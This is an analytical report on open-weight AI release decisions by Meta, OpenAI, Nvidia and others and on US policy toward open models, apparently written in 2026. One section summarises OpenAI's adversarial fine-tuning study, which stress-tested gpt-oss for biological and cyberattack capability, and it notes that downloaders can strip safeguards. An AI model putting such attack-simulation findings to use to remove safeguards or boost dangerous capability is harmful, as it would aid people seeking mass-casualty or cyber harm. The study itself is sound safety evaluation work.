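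Other things could have turned a refusal into an approval. Wang's warning concerned tests from early in training, and later, more careful tests may have been less alarming. The rules may also have changed, since in October Meta cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which is not the title of the April document. Oversight of releases changed somewhat too. Under the April rules, Wang or the company's director of alignment and risk approves each release, so the executive responsible for shipping models could also clear them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that in August Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether releases meet them.

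Better Chinese models also became public between May and October. They may have made Meta's decision easier, although under the April rules they mostly shouldn't have. Meta counts a catastrophe as new if nobody could cause it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, so it does not subtract the danger already present in Kimi K3. This is stricter than the marginal-risk test that NTIA adopted, and it prevents developers from using each release to justify the next. Other developers' models can still affect Meta's assessment in two ways, however. Meta compares each model with similar ones from other developers, and one route to the "critical" rating requires that the model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is hard to say of a model with equally good substitutes.

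### Which motives fit the dates?

Meta makes its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models. Releasing a free model of similar quality costs Meta little and forces those companies to cut prices. Zuckerberg said roughly this in 2024, explaining that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for a company that sells access to its models. This explanation fits the Llama years well. It also fits the pause, since by April 2026 Meta was offering its new model to selected business partners and preparing to charge for it.

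The return is harder to explain this way, because Meta began giving Muse away about a month after it started selling it. The licenses partly explain the decision. Muse Glimmer, which Patience thinks would have earned Meta almost nothing, is free for any use. Muse Spark Open, which more people would pay for, has a license with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", so Meta can still seek payment from some users. Muse Wonder, which is presumably worth the most, stayed closed.

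Meta also gives up training data when it publishes a model. Patience points out that Meta's paid service offered a steep discount to customers who let the company train on their requests and the model's answers. People who run the model on their own computers send back no such data, but Meta also spends nothing to serve them. That saving matters to a company that plans to spend at least $130 billion on capital projects in 2026 and whose free cash flow fell by 91% in the second quarter. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Meta's finance chief warned that failure in AI would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta has strong reasons to want both paying customers and a large following, and since April it seems to have been trying to get some of each.

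Recruiting explains less of Meta's behavior. Researchers like to publish, as Bostrom points out, so releasing models may well have helped Meta hire in 2023. But in mid-2025, when Meta was hiring most aggressively, Zuckerberg warned that it might publish less, and researchers still joined for very high pay.

Meta's dependence on other companies' devices better explains why it started publishing models again. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said he did not want to get locked into "a competitor's closed ecosystem", as TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* reported. Apple had long restricted what Meta could build for the iPhone. An always-on AI assistant needs access to a user's files, calendar and screen, and the operating system's maker controls that access. Patience thinks Meta is publishing models to reach hardware where it can get this access,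 especially personal computers. Meta's choices support his view. Its partners on Muse Glimmer included Dell, Intel and Nvidia but no phone maker, and it adapted Muse Spark Open to run on desktop Macs. But Meta has depended on Apple since the iPhone came out, so that dependence can't explain why it stopped publishing models.

Meta's rank among developers may explain the stop better. Zuckerberg had hired Wang to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company that expects to catch up has more to gain from keeping its model private. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the return was partly an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Llama 3.1 fits this explanation poorly, because Meta published it when it had nearly caught up, but Meta had no paid service to protect then.

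Politics probably affected the timing in August, when the government completed a voluntary arrangement for testing some models before release. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside Muse Glimmer, and much of it was a list of requests to Washington. He asked for fewer restrictions on training data and for legal protection of distillation, which Meta had just used to make Muse Glimmer. He also proposed that laboratories share unfinished models and lend technical staff to the government, in place of fixed review periods before each release. Meta is better placed to ask for these things if it can present itself as the American answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. One critic told Chan and Ortutay (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, open or not. Still, fear of politicians can't explain Meta's whole record. That fear would have been a reason to wait after the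 senators' letter of 2023, but Meta published Llama 2 within weeks.

Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models, even though a ban on Kimi and Qwen would serve Meta's immediate interest by removing its strongest competitors in the United States. He may have worried that a law against Chinese weights would soon cover American ones, or he may not think published weights are very dangerous. Either way, his opposition is better evidence of what he believes than his praise for openness, from which Meta profits.

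Zuckerberg's statement in July 2025 that Meta would be careful supports the safety explanation, because he made it before he had a model to apply the policy to. Meta's tests in 2026 raised concerns about biological risk, and it kept the model closed, then published a later version after more safety work. But Meta has published too little for outsiders to check whether those concerns were serious enough to stop a release on their own. Meta also had a new product to sell, which would have been reason enough to keep the weights private in April even without any biological risk.

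Meta did not describe the risks in terms of Chinese military power. Its framework lists three kinds of catastrophe, and none of them is a rival state gaining an advantage over the United States. The framework does mention AI that can automate AI research, which *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as a route to monopoly, but Meta lists it because such a system might develop faster than the company could test it. In November 2024, after reports that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, Meta opened its models to US defense agencies and kept publishing them.

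In the essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" in it, 23 of "balance of power" and none of "advertising". He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. His position resembles Musk's argument for openness, which assumes that AI could be decisive. Yet Zuckerberg wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips. As in 2024, he seems to think that rivals can have the weights as long as they have fewer chips to run them on.

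Wang's record is most consistent with a narrower fear, that open weights could help terrorists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and his co-authors objected to open weights mainly because of terrorism. A year later he gave biological risk as the main reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, and he approved of publication once Meta's tests no longer ruled it out. The paper's other main fear, that a state could turn a small lead into a monopoly, has not visibly affected what he publishes, but Meta has had no such lead to give away. Its strongest model, Muse Wonder, is closed, which is consistent with both security concerns and commercial motives.

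## What have OpenAI and other American developers published, and what have they kept?

Since GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI has published the weights of only two general-purpose language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and has kept its stronger models closed. For most other American developers, the decision to publish follows from their business. Companies that sell access to a leading model keep its weights private, while those that sell something else or have no leading model publish the weights of their best models.

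### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but declined to publish the full model. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text plausibly for several paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on November 5. By then two graduate students had trained and published a copy of about the same size, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

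The delay let OpenAI watch what people did with the smaller versions before it released the largest. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3 or GPT-4, even after a delay. It offered GPT-3 only as a paid service in 2020, and it would not disclose even the size of GPT-4 when it released that model in 2023. It continued to publish some specialized models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

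Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that competition was a more pressing reason for the company's secrecy than safety. He expected safety to become the more pressing reason once AI was so powerful that publishing it would plainly be unwise.

### gpt-oss and the "democratic rails"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had great success with its open models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Fortune (2025) reports that two months later he said an open model was coming. In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely to run more safety tests. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* attributes the delay to security concerns. OpenAI published both gpt-oss models on August 5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

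OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on its main reasoning tests and beat it in competition mathematics and on health questions. OpenAI had released o4-mini, a cheaper closed model, that April alongside the stronger o3. It was therefore giving away a model about as good as the second-best reasoning model it sold, which was less than four months old. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5, which was stronger than any of these, and kept it closed.

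OpenAI held back GPT-5 and the training data and methods behind its most advanced models, which Fortune lists among the company's "crown jewels". The gpt-oss models also handle only text, and OpenAI recommended its paid service to customers who wanted images or built-in tools. A company that offers both a free product and a paid one would want to keep some difference like this between them.

OpenAI made the strategic case for the release the same day in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which argues that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow, and calls AI models a form of soft power. OpenAI planned to offer gpt-oss to foreign governments so that they would build on "US-led rails". It hoped the models would persuade "swing states", countries that might choose either American or Chinese technology, to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic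 AI".

The railway metaphor suits closed models better than open-weight ones. A railway's owner can charge for each journey, inspect the freight and close the line. OpenAI can do the equivalent with GPT-5, but not with a copy of gpt-oss that someone has downloaded. A ministry that builds on gpt-oss may get used to OpenAI's tools and later become a paying customer, which would give the United States some influence. But the ministry could also replace gpt-oss with a Chinese model fairly easily.

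This is almost purely the general-purpose view, because it treats wide adoption as the goal. Publishing GPT-5 would have served that goal better if adoption were OpenAI's only concern, but paid use is adoption too, and OpenAI had told the White House in March that the country needed both open and closed models and did not have to choose between them. The essay also praised the White House's new AI Action Plan, which had just endorsed open weights. The argument pleased officials and did not require OpenAI to publish its main product, so it is weak evidence of what the company believes.

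### The study behind the decision

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests that contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss-120b. The OpenAI team tested how dangerous the model could become in expert hands. They thought refusal rates, which developers had usually used to judge open models, were the wrong measure because a determined attacker would alter the model first.

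They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. That could describe a rich criminal group or a small state, but not China, whose laboratories were already training such models.

To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's staff used the company's own training methods to fine-tune two versions of gpt-oss. They trained one for biology, with access to a web browser, and the other for cybersecurity, on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They then tested whether either version reached the level that OpenAI's safety rules call "High". In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, but less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, it had begun to treat a newer closed product,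 ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

For comparison, the team tested o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. All three open models were Chinese. These were the results for the biology version on OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | Subject | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
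| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Experiments that have gone wrong | Worse | Clearly better |

The last test is the best evidence that the release added something. Biologists with doctorates based its questions on procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, so a model could not look up the answers. Even before the extra training, gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the Chinese models. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1. It still did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

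OpenAI emphasized in the model card that existing open models nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. That comparison holds for the released model without a browser. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest of the open models, but the team had not fine-tuned the Chinese models in the same way, and an attacker who did would probably find a smaller difference than the one in the table. The marginal risk in biology was therefore probably small but above zero, as Wallace and colleagues also concluded.

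OpenAI had cut some of the biological material in the training data by about half, but in the team's comparison this made no noticeable difference to the model's skill in biology. That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make open models safe by filtering their training data.

The cybersecurity results were less worrying. Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's scores on professional-level puzzles, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. The team also asked the models to break into small simulated networks, and none, including o3, succeeded without hints. The fine-tuned model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and stopped too early. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system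 would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI says it adopted many of their recommendations. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited, that attackers might build better tools, and that some scores were too noisy to distinguish between models. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

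The study left out the third danger in OpenAI's rules, AI that improves itself. The team judged the model far below the High level for this danger and thought a little more training would not change that. They were probably right, but *Superintelligence Strategy* expects this capability to turn a small lead into a monopoly. The study also did not consider how useful the model would be to an army or a rival laboratory. It deals carefully with the objection about attackers but hardly addresses the one about China.

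### Has OpenAI published anything stronger since?

Since August 2025, OpenAI appears to have released new open weights only for narrow jobs. It built gpt-oss-safeguard on the gpt-oss models to sort content according to a policy the user supplies. In 2026 it added Privacy Filter, which OpenAI describes as a small model for finding and masking personal information. OpenAI's list of releases from July 9 to November 4, 2026 runs from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 and includes no open-weight model. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, which reported the first results from the company's own chip in August 2026, still used gpt-oss-120b as its open model.

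By then gpt-oss-120b was well behind. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* gives these scores on the Artificial Analysis index for June 2026:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (United States) | Closed | 61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | 54 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (United States) | Open | 48 |
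| Gemma 4 31B | Google (United States) | Open | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (United States) | Open | 33 |

Meanwhile, OpenAI's closed models became far more capable of cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Thirteen months earlier, o3 had failed to break into any of OpenAI's small practice networks unaided.

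Astra comes closer than any earlier OpenAI model to the cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues feared. Someone with the superweapon view would keep it closed, but so would a company that simply wanted to sell it. OpenAI's safety rules are another reason to keep it closed, because they require safeguards for models rated High or above, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. These rules may also be why gpt-oss has no successor. OpenAI cleared gpt-oss, which was about as good as o4-mini, after its own tests, but an open model that could compete with the best Chinese ones in late 2026 would have to be much stronger.

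### Developers with something else to sell

Anthropic, which lives by selling access to Claude, has never published the weights of a Claude model. Other American developers have published at least some of what they make:

| Developer | Main source of money | Open model | Anything better held back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising, cloud services, closed models | Gemma 4 31B | Yes, Gemini |
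| xAI | Access to its Grok models | Grok 2.5 | Yes, newer versions of Grok |
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nothing known |
| Reflection AI | Investors, and private installations for firms and governments | Beam | Nothing known |
| Thinking Machines | Investors, and a fine-tuning service | Inkling 2 Small | Unclear |
| Allen Institute for AI | Grants and donations | OLMo | Nothing known |

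Like OpenAI, Google and xAI have published weaker models than the ones they sell. Google's Gemma models are small enough for developers to run on their own machines, but they can't replace Gemini. They presumably draw some of those developers toward Google's paid services. xAI has published old models. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after it first offered Grok 2 to customers, when it was already selling Grok 4. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, once argued that AI is safest when everyone has it, but releasing a model two generations old does little to prevent a monopoly.

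Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to publish its best work, because a good free model from any developer increases demand for Nvidia's chips. On June 4, 2026, it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 550 billion weights, under an open license. Nemotron 3 Ultra was then the best open American model, but it trailed Kimi K2.6 by six points.

Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3, widened the gap that July. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed Nvidia's use of a coalition of companies to build Nemotron, 张 reports in *SemiAnalysis：Kimi K3碾压英伟达最强开源模型，美国委员会模式失灵*. The firm said that the French member, Mistral, made a mistake in early training that hurt the whole project, and that some members would not share their best ideas and data. If so, Nemotron suffered because its partners withheld work, even though Nvidia wanted to give everything away.

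Reflection AI, a startup that former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, has bet its whole business on open weights. Its co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou told Heath (2026), in *Inside Reflection*, that he hoped to release the most powerful open-weight model in the world that year. The startup announced its Beam model on October 5 and published the weights eleven days later. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reports that it also released templates for fine-tuning the model and tools for checking how changes affect its safeguards. This is more than OpenAI or Google usually publishes.

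Beam did not meet Antonoglou's goal. Reflection itself said that Beam was behind Kimi K3, though competitive at programming with GLM 5.2, an older Chinese model. Beam did worse in independent tests. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that it scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, which made it tenth among open-weight models.

A company can still make money from the tenth-best open model if some customers won't consider most of the nine ranked above it. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* that Reflection is aiming at Western companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. Reflection gives these customers the weights and hopes to charge for installing and running the model on their premises. In *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, its chief executive, Misha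 Laskin, told Constantin (2026) that customers can own intelligence only if it is open.

Finding customers this way is expensive. One stage of Beam's training used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for four weeks, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026). That is about seven million processor-hours, more than three times as many as gpt-oss-120b took, and on a much faster chip. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month on rented computing. Part of the money behind Beam comes from Nvidia itself, which has invested about $800 million in the startup.

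Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, has done better in the rankings. Its Inkling 2 Small comes fourth, behind three Chinese models, in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models from late 2026. Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so it too gains when good weights are free.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has the least to gain commercially. It publishes the training data and code of its OLMo models as well as the weights, and DigitalOcean, a cloud company, calls them one of the most open model families in the world. OLMo is mainly useful to researchers who want to study how training shapes a model. The same openness gives a foreign laboratory a complete recipe, which gpt-oss does not, but for a model well behind the frontier. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* also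 names IBM, which earns its money from software and consulting, and the startup Arcee. Both released open models in late 2025, within weeks of OLMo and Nemotron.

### Has an American company ever published the leading model?

Google published the weights of BERT in 2018 and of T5 in 2019, before language models were worth much money. Each set records on the standard tests of language understanding. Few people then thought of such models as strategic assets, and Google had no paid chatbot for them to undercut.

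Since GPT-3, no American developer seems to have published the weights of a general-purpose language model that was clearly the best in the world. Meta came closest with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, seven weeks later. OpenAI called its gpt-oss models state of the art among open-weight models, but its closed model o3 was already stronger.

By October 2026 American companies made the leading closed models and Chinese companies the leading open ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on a new version of its index, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The best model it classed as open-weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, though its developer, Moonshot AI, had not yet released the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* covers only models with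 more than 150 billion weights, and its top four are all Chinese.

The gap between the best closed and open models was 12 points on the new index, up from 3 on the old one. Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with harder ones, and 60% of the index now depends on questions or answers that developers can't see. Open models may have done well on the old index partly because their developers had trained them on material resembling the public tests, or they may be worse at the harder tasks. Either way, the closed American models were further ahead than the old scores suggested, and their developers would give up a larger lead by publishing them than outsiders had thought.

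The companies that published their best models had little lead to give away. Nvidia and Reflection released models that were weaker than Chinese models anyone could already download, and someone with the superweapon view could have released them without much worry. No American company has yet published the weights of a general-purpose model that it knew gave it a clear lead worth billions of dollars.

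## What have US officials said in favor of open weights?

Officials under both President Biden and President Trump have spoken in favor of open-weight models. Biden's Commerce Department concluded in a 2024 report that nobody had yet shown the models to be dangerous enough to restrict. Trump's advisers have gone further since 2025, arguing that the United States should lead in open models because much of the world may build on them. None of these statements gives companies a legal right to publish models or forbids them from doing so. Only the 2024 report discusses how officials would recognize a model too dangerous to publish.

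### NTIA's decision to wait

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights and advise him on them. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, requested public comments, received 332, and released its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on July 30, 2024. (The order used "dual-use foundation model" to mean a large general-purpose model with possible dangerous uses.) The report's advice to the president is not binding.

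NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter weighs three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restriction could mean a ban, export controls, licenses for recipients, or staged release. NTIA thought it might make biological weapons harder to design and slow hostile states that build on American models. But it would also hamper research, and it might drive developers and investors abroad. The danger would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, which other lawyers dispute. Restricting dual-use foundation models could also fail to stop people from making sexual images of children, because they do so with models well below 10 billion weights, which are too small to fall in that category.

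The government could promote openness through subsidies or purchasing preferences. This would help small firms and universities, but NTIA feared it would leave the government less able to understand or reduce the risks.

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA chose monitoring and found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were appropriate then, or that they never would be. The press release was more enthusiastic than the report. Its headline announced NTIA's support for open models, and its text described the recommendations as "embracing openness" (NTIA, 2024).

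One reason NTIA gave against a ban was that it would cut off the research needed to find out whether it was justified. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict models, which is risky because nobody can withdraw a published model. To address this, NTIA proposed monitoring closed models, which usually gain new abilities first, so that officials can test for dangers that open models don't yet pose. NTIA called the lag before open models catch up the "policymaking runway".

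If a closed model is found to be capable of helping novices make a dangerous virus, officials have only until open models catch up to stop developers from releasing weights with that ability. NTIA wanted the government to prepare by choosing warning signs for each risk, the level at which it would consider acting, and the possible responses. The government would restrict weights only if the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit.

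The plan is sensible, but it requires plenty of warning and a government that acts quickly. Llama 3.1, which Meta published the same month, was only about ten weeks behind the closed model it matched. That leaves very little time to agree on a threshold, find the legal authority and write a rule. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and that restrictions would work much better if other countries adopted them too.

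NTIA acknowledged that publishing some models could undermine America's technological lead by giving adversaries the most advanced ones. But it said it did not know how much American open models helped foreign armies, or how that help compared with what their countries could develop themselves.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order and told his advisers to write a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. It was signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. In the introduction, they describe the contents as "policy recommendations", so the plan changes nothing until agencies carry it out.

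In a short passage of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio give three domestic reasons to support open models. Startups can use them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and government bodies can use them with sensitive data that they can't send to an outside company. Academics often need a model's weights, and sometimes its training data, to run rigorous experiments. The plan's full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

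US officials' foreign-policy reason is that open models could become world standards in some areas of business and research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". They don't explain how setting a standard would give the US power, but presumably foreign engineers would learn American tools, and foreign firms would buy American products that work with them. In Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025), published seven weeks earlier, one speaker defined winning as the whole world consolidating "around the American tech stack", meaning the chips, models and software that people use together.

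The three also want these models to be "founded on American values". That part of the argument is weak, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to express other values. NTIA had cautioned in 2024 that applications built on American weights would not necessarily uphold democratic values.

The plan's recommendations are modest. It calls for agencies to make computing power easier for startups and academics to rent, partly by developing a financial market in it, and to expand a shared research program. It includes no payments for publishing weights. It also directs NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed monitoring open models for danger, to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them.

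Part of NTIA's idea of using closed models as a warning remains elsewhere in the plan. The three advisers warn that the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction. They ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate such systems, because adversaries will probably come to have the same dangerous capabilities as American models. But they don't connect those tests to any decision about weights, and they write that whether to publish a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

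Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration were concerned that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. The plan has traces of that concern in its foreign policy section, where it calls for preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Downloading a free American model is about the easiest way for an adversary to free-ride.

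### Why give away models and withhold chips?

The same plan calls for tighter controls on chips. It asks agencies to explore using location features in advanced AI chips to check that the chips are not in countries of concern. It also asks them to watch for smuggling and to restrict parts of chipmaking machines that existing rules don't cover. The stated reason is that computing power enables "novel military capabilities", so the United States should deny it to adversaries.

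One explanation is that the government can withhold chips much more effectively than models. The plan points out that the United States and its close allies have near-monopolies on many of the components and processes needed to make chips. A buyer they refuse has few alternatives. But a model costs almost nothing to copy, and a country that can't get an American one can download a Chinese one.

The two policies can also support each other. A foreign ministry that adopts a free American model needs hardware to run it, and the Trump administration wants to sell it that hardware. In its AI Action Plan, the administration proposes to export complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Although the government can't limit an open model to allies, it can decide which countries get the chips. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action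 Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interprets the export plan as an attempt to make partners dependent, on the assumption that they will still need American technology even if they have powerful open models. Janet Egan, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), describes it as a shift from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it.

A conflict with the chip controls remains if they are meant to keep rivals from having strong models. Publishing such models defeats that purpose, as NTIA warned in 2024, because a rival no longer needs the chips to train its own.

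Export controls can still work after the weights are public if they are meant to limit how many copies a rival can run and how quickly it can train its next model. Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because too much innovation now spreads through open releases. The plan does not state the purpose of the controls, but its combination of policies makes most sense if they are meant to limit how much AI a rival can use.

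### NSPM-11: open models for soldiers and spies

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other security bodies to adopt AI faster. Unlike the Action Plan, it is an order, but it binds only the government and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

The memorandum instructs these agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" from a range of suppliers. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), changes "or" to "and", which makes the endorsement sound stronger. An agency could apparently comply with the memorandum's wording without using any open models. The memorandum also orders agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff without delay, and in practice those are closed.

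A different clause gives agencies a stronger reason to choose open weights. It requires them to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can forbid a supplier from doing this, but if an agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer has no way to do it.

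A foreign army using the same weights gets the same protection. The memorandum doesn't cover this because it is about what American agencies should use, not what companies should publish.

Trump promises in the memorandum to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is very close to the superweapon view. Yet most of his instructions concern adoption: faster purchasing, more computing power, recruitment, and staff training. Ding and Dafoe could have recommended much the same for a general-purpose technology. Officials have also long used words like "decisive" about all kinds of military equipment, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Trump or his advisers expect from AI.

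The order to protect the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies" is harder to reconcile with publishing weights widely. Agencies must help willing companies defend these technologies, including against "malicious distillation attacks", but nobody can block the distillation of a model whose weights are public. The administration's policy is therefore coherent only if American companies keep their best models closed, as they have so far done voluntarily.

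### Cairncross at Black Hat

In August 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave one of the administration's clearest endorsements of open models at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), he said the administration was looking for ways to build American open-source AI, "make it competitive" and make it the preferred choice of "planet Earth". He was speaking with Misha Laskin, whose company, Reflection AI, depends on open weights for its business.

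He called open source a "vital" part of American AI because it serves startups and developers who might otherwise have no access to the most advanced systems. His remarks have no legal force, and he spoke more of wanting to find policies than of any already chosen. They are still notable because his office defends the country against hackers, which gives him more reason than most officials to worry about publishing models that can hack. On the same day, the White House told developers that its new testing framework would not cover open-weight models.

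Cairncross also argued against conventional regulation, saying that any rules would be obsolete within 48 hours. He preferred a flexible arrangement in which the government and companies share information and respond quickly to problems. This approach suits closed models much better than open ones, because nobody can withdraw an open model after release. If AI moves too fast for regulators, that is also a reason to test open models carefully before releasing them.

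The phrase "make it competitive" implies that American open models were behind. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many of them were more advanced than most closed models made abroad, so publishing one might have given a rival something it lacked. By August 2026, China's Kimi K3 was ahead of every American open model. Releasing American models that catch up with Kimi K3 would give China little that it doesn't already have, so the official's endorsement is weaker evidence of how he would treat a model that was far ahead.

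### The list that omits open weights

Two weeks later the administration published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). Congress requires such a strategy, and this is the first White House document with that title since 1995, according to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026). An appendix updates the government's list of critical and emerging technologies, naming 14 areas that agencies are supposed to prioritize in research.

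The US critical technology list has 12 narrower fields under AI and autonomy, and open-weight AI is not one of them. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, points out that the strategy includes digital assets and brain-computer interfaces but never mentions open weights or open-source software.

The omission probably means little. The list includes "foundation models", which covers both open and closed ones, and nearly all the entries describe what a technology does, not how its owner distributes it. The White House also says that the narrower fields are only examples. Officials still have to write a more detailed plan for AI, which could address open weights. At most, the list suggests that Cairncross's enthusiasm had not spread to the people who set research priorities.

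In the strategy, the White House seeks "clear technological superiority" in undersea warfare and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy. Given that weaker goal, it seems to regard today's AI as one important military technology among several, not the one that will decide the next war. But the strategy also warns that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It says it is uncertain when and how some technologies will affect national security.

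### Harmless, useful or influential?

Officials who praise open models tend not to distinguish between three claims about them, that they are harmless, that they are useful at home, and that they spread American influence. Each could be true without the others. For example, a model that helps hospitals could also help an enemy's intelligence service, and a harmless model might be too weak for anyone abroad to adopt.

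| Statement | Are open models harmless? | Are they useful at home? | Do they spread American influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Unknown, so keep watching | Yes | Probably |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Not discussed in the passage on open models | Yes | Yes |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Not discussed | Yes, for security agencies | Not discussed |
| Cairncross, August 2026 | No such claim reported | Yes | Yes, if they become competitive |

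The claim that open models are useful at home is compatible with either view of AI. Nuclear physics gives a country both electricity and bombs. Similarly, someone who sees AI as a superweapon can agree that it helps startups and universities, but would add that these benefits don't settle whether to give the weights to everyone else.

The claim about influence fits the general-purpose view better, because it treats wide use as the source of power. It is still compatible with the superweapon view as long as American companies win over foreign engineers with their weaker models and keep their best ones private, which is roughly what OpenAI and Google do. The two would conflict if officials wanted companies to seek that influence by publishing their strongest models.

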